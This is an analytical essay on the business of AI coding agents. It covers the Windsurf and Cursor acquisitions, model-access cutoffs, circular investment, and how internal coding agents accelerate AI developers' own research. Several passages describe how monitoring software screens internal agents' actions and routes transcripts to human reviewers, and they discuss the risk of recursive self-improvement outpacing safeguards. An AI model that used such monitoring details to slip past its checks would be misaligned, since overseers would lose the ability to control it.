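MIT classmates founded Windsurf in 2021 under the name Codeium. Its editor offered programmers Claude and other models from outside companies. According to Sacra, the product cost more to run than users paid for it, and most of that cost was fees for frontier models.

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. OpenAI had just released Codex, and the purchase would have brought it staff, technology and users. Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had earlier approached Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, but Anysphere did not want to sell.

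A month later, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off almost all of Windsurf's access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Programmers could still use Claude inside Windsurf through their own API accounts, paying Anthropic directly, so Anthropic could keep them as customers without selling through Windsurf. Windsurf objected that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. To keep its users, it temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

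Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was taking Windsurf over. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of compute, but later events suggest that ownership mattered more. Within six weeks Windsurf had a different buyer and full access to the latest Claude models, and its new chief executive announced that "we're friends with Anthropic again", according to VentureBeat.

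OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through on 11 July, after its exclusive right to negotiate had expired. The deal failed partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's intellectual property, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Google immediately hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff, and licensed the company's technology. It paid about $2.4 billion and took no stake, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Large developers often use such deals to get people and technology quickly, without the risk that regulators will delay or block a full purchase.

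Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf for an undisclosed sum. Cognition told its staff that Windsurf came with more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue. Google had paid four-fifths of OpenAI's offer without getting the product or any of those customers. Most of Windsurf's value to a developer with its own models therefore seems to have been in its engineers and technology, though Google may also have paid something to keep them away from OpenAI.

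### Cursor

Cursor depended on the same suppliers but grew much larger. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) puts its annual revenue at $65 million in November 2024 and $200 million in April 2025. By early 2026, outside estimates had reached $2 billion.

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling flat-price subscriptions that Cursor could hardly match. Without a negotiated discount, a reseller that matched the $200 subscription in the earlier example would pay its supplier $1,000 and lose $800.

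*Wrapper's delight* (Sawers, 2025) describes how both editors turned to models of their own. Cursor made Composer 2, released in March 2026, by further training Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, and it cost at most a tenth as much as Opus per output token, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A company's own benchmark is weak evidence of quality, but the price difference was significant for a company that had been paying for Opus.

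Its successor, Composer 2.5, came close to GPT-5.5 at coding and cost less. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that Cursor only needs a model that solves programmers' problems quickly and cheaply, not one that is good at everything.

Larger models needed more compute than Cursor had. In April 2026 the company announced a $10 billion collaboration with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February and had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. As the investor Tunguz explains the deal, a seller of coding agents needs compute, models and a way to reach programmers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three. Cursor could reach programmers, while SpaceX had compute and Grok models, which had lost much of their popularity.

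SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June, days after SpaceX's own shares began trading. The price was $60 billion, nearly seven times Cursor's valuation a year earlier, and SpaceX paid it entirely in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX was worth about $2.64 trillion, so the price was just over 2% of the company's value.

SpaceX's AI unit released the first joint product, Grok 4.5, on 8 July, before the purchase had closed. It had trained the model with Cursor and offered it on every Cursor plan. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the company's own chart, it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks.

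### OpenAI's deadline of 12 November

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to the post, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that his admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

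OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said Cursor would get no future models, including Astra. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers. He had a reason to play down the loss, but if he was right, neither company had much revenue at stake.

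OpenAI announced a temporary extension on 12 November, so programmers did not lose access. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that at the end of the month OpenAI still had not said how long the extension would last, and that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November.

Two days after the renaming, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

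The research firm IDC saw the planned withdrawal as a way for OpenAI to strengthen Codex, and argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that it turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". The reversal fits OpenAI's explanation somewhat better than IDC's, because the new protections address the problem OpenAI named in August. But OpenAI may also have used the deadline to get better terms, and only the undisclosed parts of the agreement could show whether it did.

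Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown responded to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor by saying that Anthropic would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor". A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf because a rival was about to buy it. SpaceX was also a rival, and was training Grok to beat Claude. One difference is that SpaceX rents Anthropic a great deal of computing capacity. Cursor was also a much bigger customer than Windsurf had been.

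### Why a reseller looks for its own model

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reseller collects $100 million a year from programmers and pays $90 million to rent models. It then trains its own model, which does half the work at a fifth of the cost. Its annual bill falls to $54 million, with $45 million for rented models and $9 million for its own, saving $36 million a year. If training cost $24 million, the savings cover it in eight months.

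If the supplier halves its API prices, the saving falls to $13.5 million and the model takes about 21 months to pay for itself. Price cuts by developers therefore weaken a reseller's financial reason to train its own model, but they don't remove the risk that the supplier will withdraw, which became much more plausible after June 2025.

The developer can also lose money by cutting off a reseller. If serving the reseller costs the developer half of the $90 million it receives, it earns $45 million a year from the arrangement. If it cut the reseller off and every programmer moved to its own tool at the same prices, it would collect $100 million and earn $55 million, so it would come out ahead only if at least 82% of them moved. A developer that is short of compute loses nothing, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Anthropic was in that position in June 2025, so the shortage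 that Kaplan mentioned meant it lost little by refusing a rival, even if the rivalry was the main reason.

This mechanism has reinforced existing competitors more than it has created new ones. Cursor's Composer models and Cognition's models are both built on other companies' open-weight models, and Sacra says Cognition still uses rented models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own. Such models put pressure on prices, but they depend on another company to do the most expensive part of the training. Google hired Windsurf's leading engineers and SpaceX bought Cursor, and both buyers already trained frontier models. The SpaceX deal matters more for the race, because SpaceX had plenty of compute but few programmers among its customers, and Cursor gave it a reason to keep investing in coding.

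Resellers that build on open-weight models also gain when those models improve. When Moonshot releases a better model, Cursor can build on it for free or for a modest licence fee, and can then bargain harder with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google can make money from a stronger Claude because they own large stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, and resell Claude to their own cloud customers. Gains in the value of those stakes have already added billions to their reported profits, according to NDTV Profit. Google and AMD were among the buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement in November 2026.

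These arrangements have led to complaints that the money moves in a circle. The table traces one dollar from Google to Anthropic and back, using an invented figure of 60 cents for what it costs Google to provide $1 worth of computing.

| Step | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys new shares | Pays $1 and receives shares worth $1 | Receives $1 in cash |
| Anthropic buys computing | Receives $1 and records it as revenue | Pays $1 and records it as a cost |
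| Google runs the machines | Pays 60 cents for chips, power and staff | Trains or serves a model |
| Result | 60 cents less cash, shares that cost $1, and 40 cents of profit | Computing worth $1, and more shares outstanding |

The revenue is circular because Google paid for the sale with its own cash. Its cloud business appears to grow even though no outside customer has spent anything. If investors value Google more highly because of that growth, they are partly rewarding it for spending its own money.

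Google has paid sixty cents to chipmakers, power companies and employees, and that money doesn't come back. The machines did real work, and if Anthropic fails, Google loses what it spent on them. Google is in effect paying for its Anthropic shares with computing, at a discount equal to its profit margin.

How much this matters depends on who pays for the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, payments from Anthropic's customers could have covered its compute bill. The suppliers' investments are also small compared with the contracts. Google's $10 billion purchase in November equals about 9% of the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Google. Amazon had invested $8 billion by October 2025 and later promised up to $25 billion more, for a total of at most 30% of the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Customers or other investors must supply the rest.

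Some of the money that customers pay AI developers can return to those customers. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, sells it compute, and buys Claude for GitHub Copilot, so a dollar that Microsoft pays for Claude can come back as payment for compute. But a programmer has usually paid for Copilot first, so the money originally came from outside the two companies.

If Anthropic's revenue fell short of its spending commitments, it would have to pay its suppliers with investors' cash, including cash the suppliers themselves had invested. A larger proportion of the payments would then be the suppliers' own money returning to them, at the time when Anthropic's business was weakest. A supplier that had counted on both its sales to Anthropic and its Anthropic shares could lose the sales and the value of the shares at the same time.

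A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer may gain more from those shares than from its sales to the developer. At a margin of 40%, a $110 billion contract earns $44 billion over about a decade. A hypothetical 10% stake gains $100 billion if the developer's value rises by $1 trillion, roughly as much as Anthropic's value rose between February and November 2026. The supplier doesn't realize this gain until it sells the stake, and the stake could lose value before then.

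Google also has a reason to hold back, since it loses a sale whenever a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, but it earns something from coding whichever model wins. SpaceX is in a similar position, since it competes through Grok, sells other developers' models in Grok Build and rents out its machines. Besides Anthropic, its customers include Reflection, a start-up that makes open models and agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That would total $6.3 billion over 42 months, although either company can leave on 90 days' notice. A supplier like this profits more when many developers want to train at once than when any one of them succeeds.

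Suppliers can influence a developer through what they charge for capacity, when they deliver it, and where they place the developer's models in their cloud marketplaces. The best evidence that a supplier's financing rewards growth is that Anthropic would owe higher interest on the Broadcom notes if it missed its revenue conditions. Anthropic could meet those conditions by selling more of an existing model, but its newest models bring in most of its sales.

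Financial investors have fewer conflicting interests. a16z backed both Cursor and OpenAI, so it could profit from spending on AI coding products even when the two companies competed to sell to the same programmers. Investors can withhold capital or demand a lower price, and some did so before Anthropic's share sale. They were judging what the company was worth, which doesn't show whether they wanted it to develop models faster or slower.

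### Employees

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares. They usually earn these shares gradually over several years (called vesting), and often receive none if they leave in the first year. An Anthropic employee who held shares worth $1 million in February 2026 would have had up to $4 million by November, less the effect of new shares the company issued in between.

Employees have influence mainly because they might leave. Google paid $2.4 billion largely to get a small group of Windsurf's engineers. Cognition then bought what remained of the company and, to keep its staff, gave every employee shares, waived the initial waiting period and sped up vesting. A developer that falls behind has more trouble hiring and keeping people, because its shares are less attractive and ambitious researchers may want to work on the best model.

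That gives managers a reason to keep up with rivals. There is less evidence that employees press for speed. The Windsurf deals show how much the buyers valued engineers, but not that engineers asked for earlier model releases. Employees who hold shares also stand to lose money if a rushed release causes an accident or a lawsuit, and those whose shares have fully vested can afford to resign over a disagreement.

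### Corporate customers

A company that buys coding tools gains when a stronger model finishes more of its tasks. If its competitors buy the same model, they may pass some of the gain on to customers through lower prices. The company still can't safely do without the model, because its costs would then be higher than theirs.

Customers can influence developers by moving their spending, and those without long contracts can do it quickly. SpaceX's behaviour suggests that customers do have this influence. It owns Grok and wants programmers to use it, but it kept models from Anthropic and Google in its editor, and Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on choice. SpaceX would have had little reason to advertise its rivals' products if it could ignore its customers.

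Customers often use this influence to demand something other than the strongest model. The companies that rationed their employees' use of advanced models, for example, wanted lower bills. Developers then have a reason to make their models cheaper to run, which takes a different kind of research from making them stronger.

### Governments

Governments gain from stronger models through tax revenue, investment, better cyber defences and military uses. They also fear that another country will get the same abilities first. A model that finds faults in software can help a country repair its own systems or attack another's, so a government may want its domestic developers to move quickly and foreign ones to move slowly.

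Governments matter less as customers than their size suggests. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so its contract was worth at most a little more than one day's revenue. A government contract can still help a developer win other customers who worry about security.

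Governments have far more influence through the law. In the summer of 2026, a US government order made Anthropic switch off its top models, which no investor or customer could have done. Governments can also speed up development. President Trump presented the Stargate infrastructure plan at the White House, although private companies were to pay for it. The US government has promoted building capacity and restricted the use of the resulting models, and neither action shows a settled preference for speed.

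### Software companies and programmers

Many software companies have reason to fear better coding agents. A customer that can write its own replacement for a program, or that needs fewer employees to use it, will buy fewer licenses. In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let Cowork, its agent for office tasks, do legal and other professional work. Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal information, lost more than a tenth of their value in a day.

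Share prices can fall this far before a company loses any customers. A simple formula values a company at next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. With a required return of 10% and expected growth of 6%, investors pay 25 times cash flow. If expected growth drops to 4%, they pay 16.7 times, a third less, even if the company's current sales haven't changed. The fall in February therefore reflected investors' fears, and they may have been wrong about some of the companies.

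The threatened companies have done little to slow AI developers down. Most have a stronger incentive to add agents to their own products, as Snowflake did, and to charge by usage instead of per seat. They then pay AI developers for the models those agents run on, so even companies that lose from AI progress can help fund the next model.

Programmers are in a similar position. Suppose an employer has 100 programmers and an agent lets each produce 30% more. If the employer needs no more software than before, 77 programmers can do the work. If cheaper software leads it to want 50% more, it needs 115. Whether faster progress eliminates jobs depends on how much more software people want as its price falls, and the effect may differ for experienced engineers and beginners. Someone who checks and directs agents may become more valuable, while someone who mostly wrote simple code has less to offer.

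An individual programmer can't slow the change by refusing to use the tools, because colleagues who do use them will produce more. Programmers have more influence over which product their employer buys than over how fast AI developers improve it.

### Buyers who want stability

Some buyers would prefer a model that stays the same. A company that has tested its software with one model has to test it again with the next, which may no longer handle a task the company relies on even if it performs better on average.

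OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models for shutdown in its API on 11 December 2026, with six months' notice. Requests to these models after that date will return an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have trained further on their own data will stop working the same day.

The recommended replacement can also cost more. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. OpenAI suggests replacing it with GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1 and $5. The bill for a customer that uses a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month would rise from $450 to $1,500. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $150, but the customer would first have to find out whether it was good enough.

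Subscribers see the models they use replaced faster. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT and Codex on 23 December, about five months after releasing it. Some users threatened to cancel, and one said that no newer model came close to it for cybersecurity research, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). People who post complaints are not a representative sample. OpenAI explained that retiring old models frees compute for newer ones. When compute is scarce, customers who want stability therefore compete for it with customers who want the latest model.

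Buyers who value stability most can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no supplier can withdraw it, but they give up some capability and take on the work of running it. When these buyers switch, developers of closed models lose the customers least interested in frequent releases and hear mostly from those who want new models.

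## Does selling coding agents speed up the seller's own research?

Unlike most products, a coding agent can help build its own successor. AI developers need software to prepare data, train models, run experiments and test the results. The agents they sell to programmers can write much of this software, so an improvement that attracts customers can also speed up the developer's own research.

A developer can use a coding agent to speed up its own research without selling it. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code for months before it went on sale, and a developer could keep its best agent to itself. Selling the agent helps research by bringing in money for compute and complaints that show where the agent fails. But customers also use computing capacity that researchers want, and rivals can buy the agent or train their own models on its answers.

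### The research feedback loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the machines and the supervision of training, while research involves deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a finer division into six phases, which Epoch AI developed. If a developer's agent gave up too early on long repair jobs, for example, the work of fixing it might go like this:

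1. **Decide.** Researchers choose this problem over others and set aside compute for it.
2. **Design.** A researcher proposes training the model on longer tasks, and an agent helps to turn the idea into a specification.
3. **Build.** Agents write most of the training code, the practice tasks and the tests that grade them.
4. **Run.** Agents start small training runs, watch for faults and restart runs that crash.
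5. **Analyse.** Agents collect and compare the results, and researchers judge whether the improvement is real.
6. **Communicate.** An agent drafts a report, and managers decide whether to use the method in the next large training run.

If the method works, the next model is better at long repair jobs, including those in the developer's own code, and the cycle repeats with a stronger agent.

OpenAI's records of its own agents show a similar division of labour. In January 2026 its researchers used agents mainly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they were using them more for every kind of work, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at the regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People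 at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

People can check only a small part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Monitoring software checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. The software also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and sends about 50 of them to a person.

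### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. According to Business Standard, Anthropic also reports in its share-sale filing that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of the code went into use without human corrections. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if people wrote nearly all the code in 2024 and still wrote 10% of the larger amount, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as before. More likely, Claude's share of the volume is closer to 98%, or Anthropic counts contributions in a way that has little to do with volume.

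Neither number measures the value of the code, so a 45-fold increase in code doesn't mean 45 times as much research. An agent may write 500 lines where a careful programmer would write 50. It may also write tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, though those tools can still be useful.

Anthropic's second measure is the value of its internal use of Claude at customer prices. In April 2026, this value exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. This value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month.

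Customer prices overstate what the agents cost Anthropic to run. Serving paying customers cost about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so $100 million of internal use at customer prices might need only $15 million of computing. But when customers want more capacity than Anthropic has, that internal use also means giving up about $100 million in sales. In both cases, the customer price measures how much the staff used Claude, not how much they gained from it.

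The third measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (AI works with no human involved). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on at least another 64%, which put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and a model might overrate or underrate its own part in the work.

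The index can't be converted directly into a speed, because the same score is consistent with different overall speedups. Suppose the percentages represent the time people would have needed for each kind of work, the 26% now takes them no time, and the last 10% takes as long as before. Research then goes 1.6 times as fast overall if collaboration makes the other 64% go 1.25 times as fast, and 2.4 times as fast if collaboration doubles the speed of that 64%.

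### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at API prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to $138,000 a year, nearly three times the $50,000 that Snowflake's chief executive gave for heavy users. The top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day each, or $1.6 million a year. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

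Agents in that organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the people worked. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would run for about 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day, or 17 for each of its 5,300 employees. The higher figure doesn't show that Anthropic has automated more of its research, because the two companies count agents differently and an agent can spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish.

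The agents' results are more informative than the hours. OpenAI found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, so the true success rates may differ.

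OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025. The company's compute had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

### How much faster does research go?

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a ten-day project includes five days of coding and an agent does the coding 45 times as fast, the project still takes 5.1 days, so it goes about twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

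1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

| Share of the work that agents speed up | That share is 4 times as fast | 45 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14 | 20 |

If coding is half of a job and agents already do it 45 times as fast, making it instant would barely shorten the job. Having agents speed up 80% of the job instead of half would save far more time.

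At Anthropic, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day would now have at least 4,500 to check, which would take more than 22 hours at 200 lines an hour. Claude also reviews code, which eases the shortage of reviewers but leaves people with less direct knowledge of what they approve. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects compute to become a more important limit.

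*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the claim in its title. It estimates that the gain was equivalent to all Anthropic staff working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The essay calls these low-confidence guesses, but expects that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4.

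Progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need compute. If, for illustration, progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute, then with compute fixed, making researchers 1.55 times as productive speeds up progress by about 25%, and making them four times as productive doubles it. The disagreement over productivity is therefore also about whether progress has sped up modestly or dramatically. Redwood's guess is about a model from the spring, and Anthropic's use of its own agents has since grown many times over, so the gain may now be larger.

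Anthropic had trouble measuring this even for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it judged that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had come close to the top score on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems. One employee changing their answer would shift the survey result by about six percentage points.

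Evidence from the summer and autumn also points to a limited effect. In the system card (safety report) released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress. A company that sells coding agents has little reason to understate how much they help research, though it may have reason to avoid crossing one of its own safety thresholds.

Agents also do worse when nobody has defined the task for them. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later. The answers in such a test are already known. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test by giving agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did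 all the engineering in two case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, but the results suggest that agents had progressed more in engineering than in judging what counts as a good result.

Better agents can speed up the research that produces the next agents, but this feedback can fade. Suppose a new agent makes research 10% faster, which leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 20%. If each gain instead led to another at least as large, progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so agents have to help more just to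 maintain the same pace.

Todd reached a similar view earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up, somewhat less than twofold as of September and well below what one would expect from the figures on code.

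### The warning in the November filing

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic added a warning to the risk section of its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. The threshold comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's warning concerns models it had not yet finished. The warning is based on internal estimates and the company's expectations for its next models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. The warning is therefore compatible with the September system card, which covers an existing model.

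Anthropic also admitted that it had been slow to notice when its development sped up in the past and might be slow again. It could therefore cross the threshold some time before it says so. The company warned that models might improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used for research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute.

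The amendment also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Anthropic does not expect that Claude could safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company is considering a policy change that would keep people in control of the work.

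IT之家 mentions sceptics who suspect that the warning is partly advertising, since a company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its product will soon improve itself. Anthropic does present the loop as an advantage elsewhere in the filing, telling investors that internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". thezvi reads the loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without the loop.

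Companies also list risks in a registration document partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so they have a reason to include events that may never happen. The word "may" also commits Anthropic to very little. The warning is decent evidence that Anthropic's managers took the possibility seriously in November, but weak evidence about when it will happen.

### Customers and researchers compete for compute

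When a developer sells computing time to customers, its own researchers can't use that time. This conflict became acute for Anthropic in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned its capacity for growth of ten times a year, but that revenue and usage grew at a pace of 80 times a year in the first quarter.

Amodei's figure of 80-fold growth must be an annual pace, although InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports him as claiming it for the first quarter alone. The same page shows run-rate revenue rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter, slightly more than threefold. Revenue that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year.

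Tenfold growth per year is about 1.8-fold growth per quarter, so three months at the faster pace would put demand 68% above plan. If Anthropic had meant to use 20 of every 100 machines for customers, serving everyone would have taken about 34, and its researchers would have lost 14 of their 80 machines, or about a sixth. Anthropic could instead have protected research by turning customers away, and programmers did run into Claude's usage limits.

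Anthropic spent about five times as much on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as it did a year earlier. Research might have gone faster if it had also had the machines used to serve customers, but it still had far more compute than before the coding boom.

Whether a sale pays for more research later depends on how much the customer pays for each hour of computing. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. After paying for that computing, sales partners and marketing, Anthropic had about $4.50 left. Selling an hour of computing could therefore pay for up to four and a half hours of computing for research, if Anthropic paid the same hourly price for both, before salaries and other costs.

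| Type of sale | Revenue per $1 of computing | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Average sale, first half of 2026 | $6.80 | $4.50 |
| Sale at half the average revenue per dollar of computing | $3.40 | about $1.70 |
| Heavy $200 subscriber who uses $150 of computing | $1.33 | $0.33 |
| Heavy $200 subscriber who uses $300 of computing | $0.67 | a loss of $0.33 |

This calculation uses the hypothetical subscribers from the earlier example and doesn't subtract partner fees or marketing costs. Many coding sales probably earn less than average because agents use so much compute. A subscriber who uses the full allowance may fund little or no research, and a generous promotion can slow research now and later.

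Anthropic orders most of its compute far ahead, so a sale takes an hour of machine time from researchers today and pays for new machines a year or more later. Anthropic can get machines sooner by renting at short notice, but this costs more. At three times the usual price, the $4.50 from an average sale would still buy an hour and a half. If no supplier has machines to rent, the researchers have to wait.

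A developer may value an hour of research today more than four hours next year if it believes the hour today would help it release a stronger model before a rival does. But research next year will benefit from better agents. Developers that expect the feedback loop to strengthen therefore have a reason to sell now and buy more compute later, as long as they don't fall too far behind in the meantime.

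Selling a coding agent takes little computing capacity away from research when the machines would otherwise be idle. If programmers use the agent mostly during working hours, researchers can run experiments on the same machines at night.

Internal agents have become another large user of compute. If the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude doubled every month, it grew about 32-fold from April to September. If April's use was worth as much as that month's payroll, and payroll was $100 million, September's use would have been worth $3.2 billion at customer prices, more than half of what customers paid Anthropic in an average month that quarter. If computing cost 15% of the customer price, that use would have needed about $480 million of computing, or roughly 15% of Anthropic's monthly compute bill. The payroll figure is a guess and growth was probably uneven, but at anything like this scale,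 an agent that helps a researcher write code also leaves less compute for that researcher's experiments.

Compute also moves easily from one kind of research to another. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the compute its teams used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. They used 17% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses for nearly all the capacity, so capacity that goes to customers probably displaces useful experiments too.

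The loop can ease the shortage if agents help find ways to train and run models with less compute. Infobae reports that Anthropic calls such advances "compute multipliers" and credits its internal use of Claude with some of them. If a better method cut the cost of serving customers by 10%, Anthropic could have moved about $240 million of computing to research in the first half of 2026 while serving the same customers. A method that halved the compute needed for an experiment would let researchers run twice as many on the same machines. Such gains would reduce the trade-off between selling and research, but customers may also use more answers if they become cheaper.

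## What do economic models of races predict?

A developer that divides its compute between customers and research also has to guess what its rivals will do. Economists have modelled such decisions since the 1960s, mostly for companies trying to invent a cheaper way to make an existing product. Some models predict that competition speeds up research and others predict that it doesn't, largely because they differ in their assumptions about how secure the leader is and how easily a follower can overtake it.

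### The leader's reasons to wait or hurry

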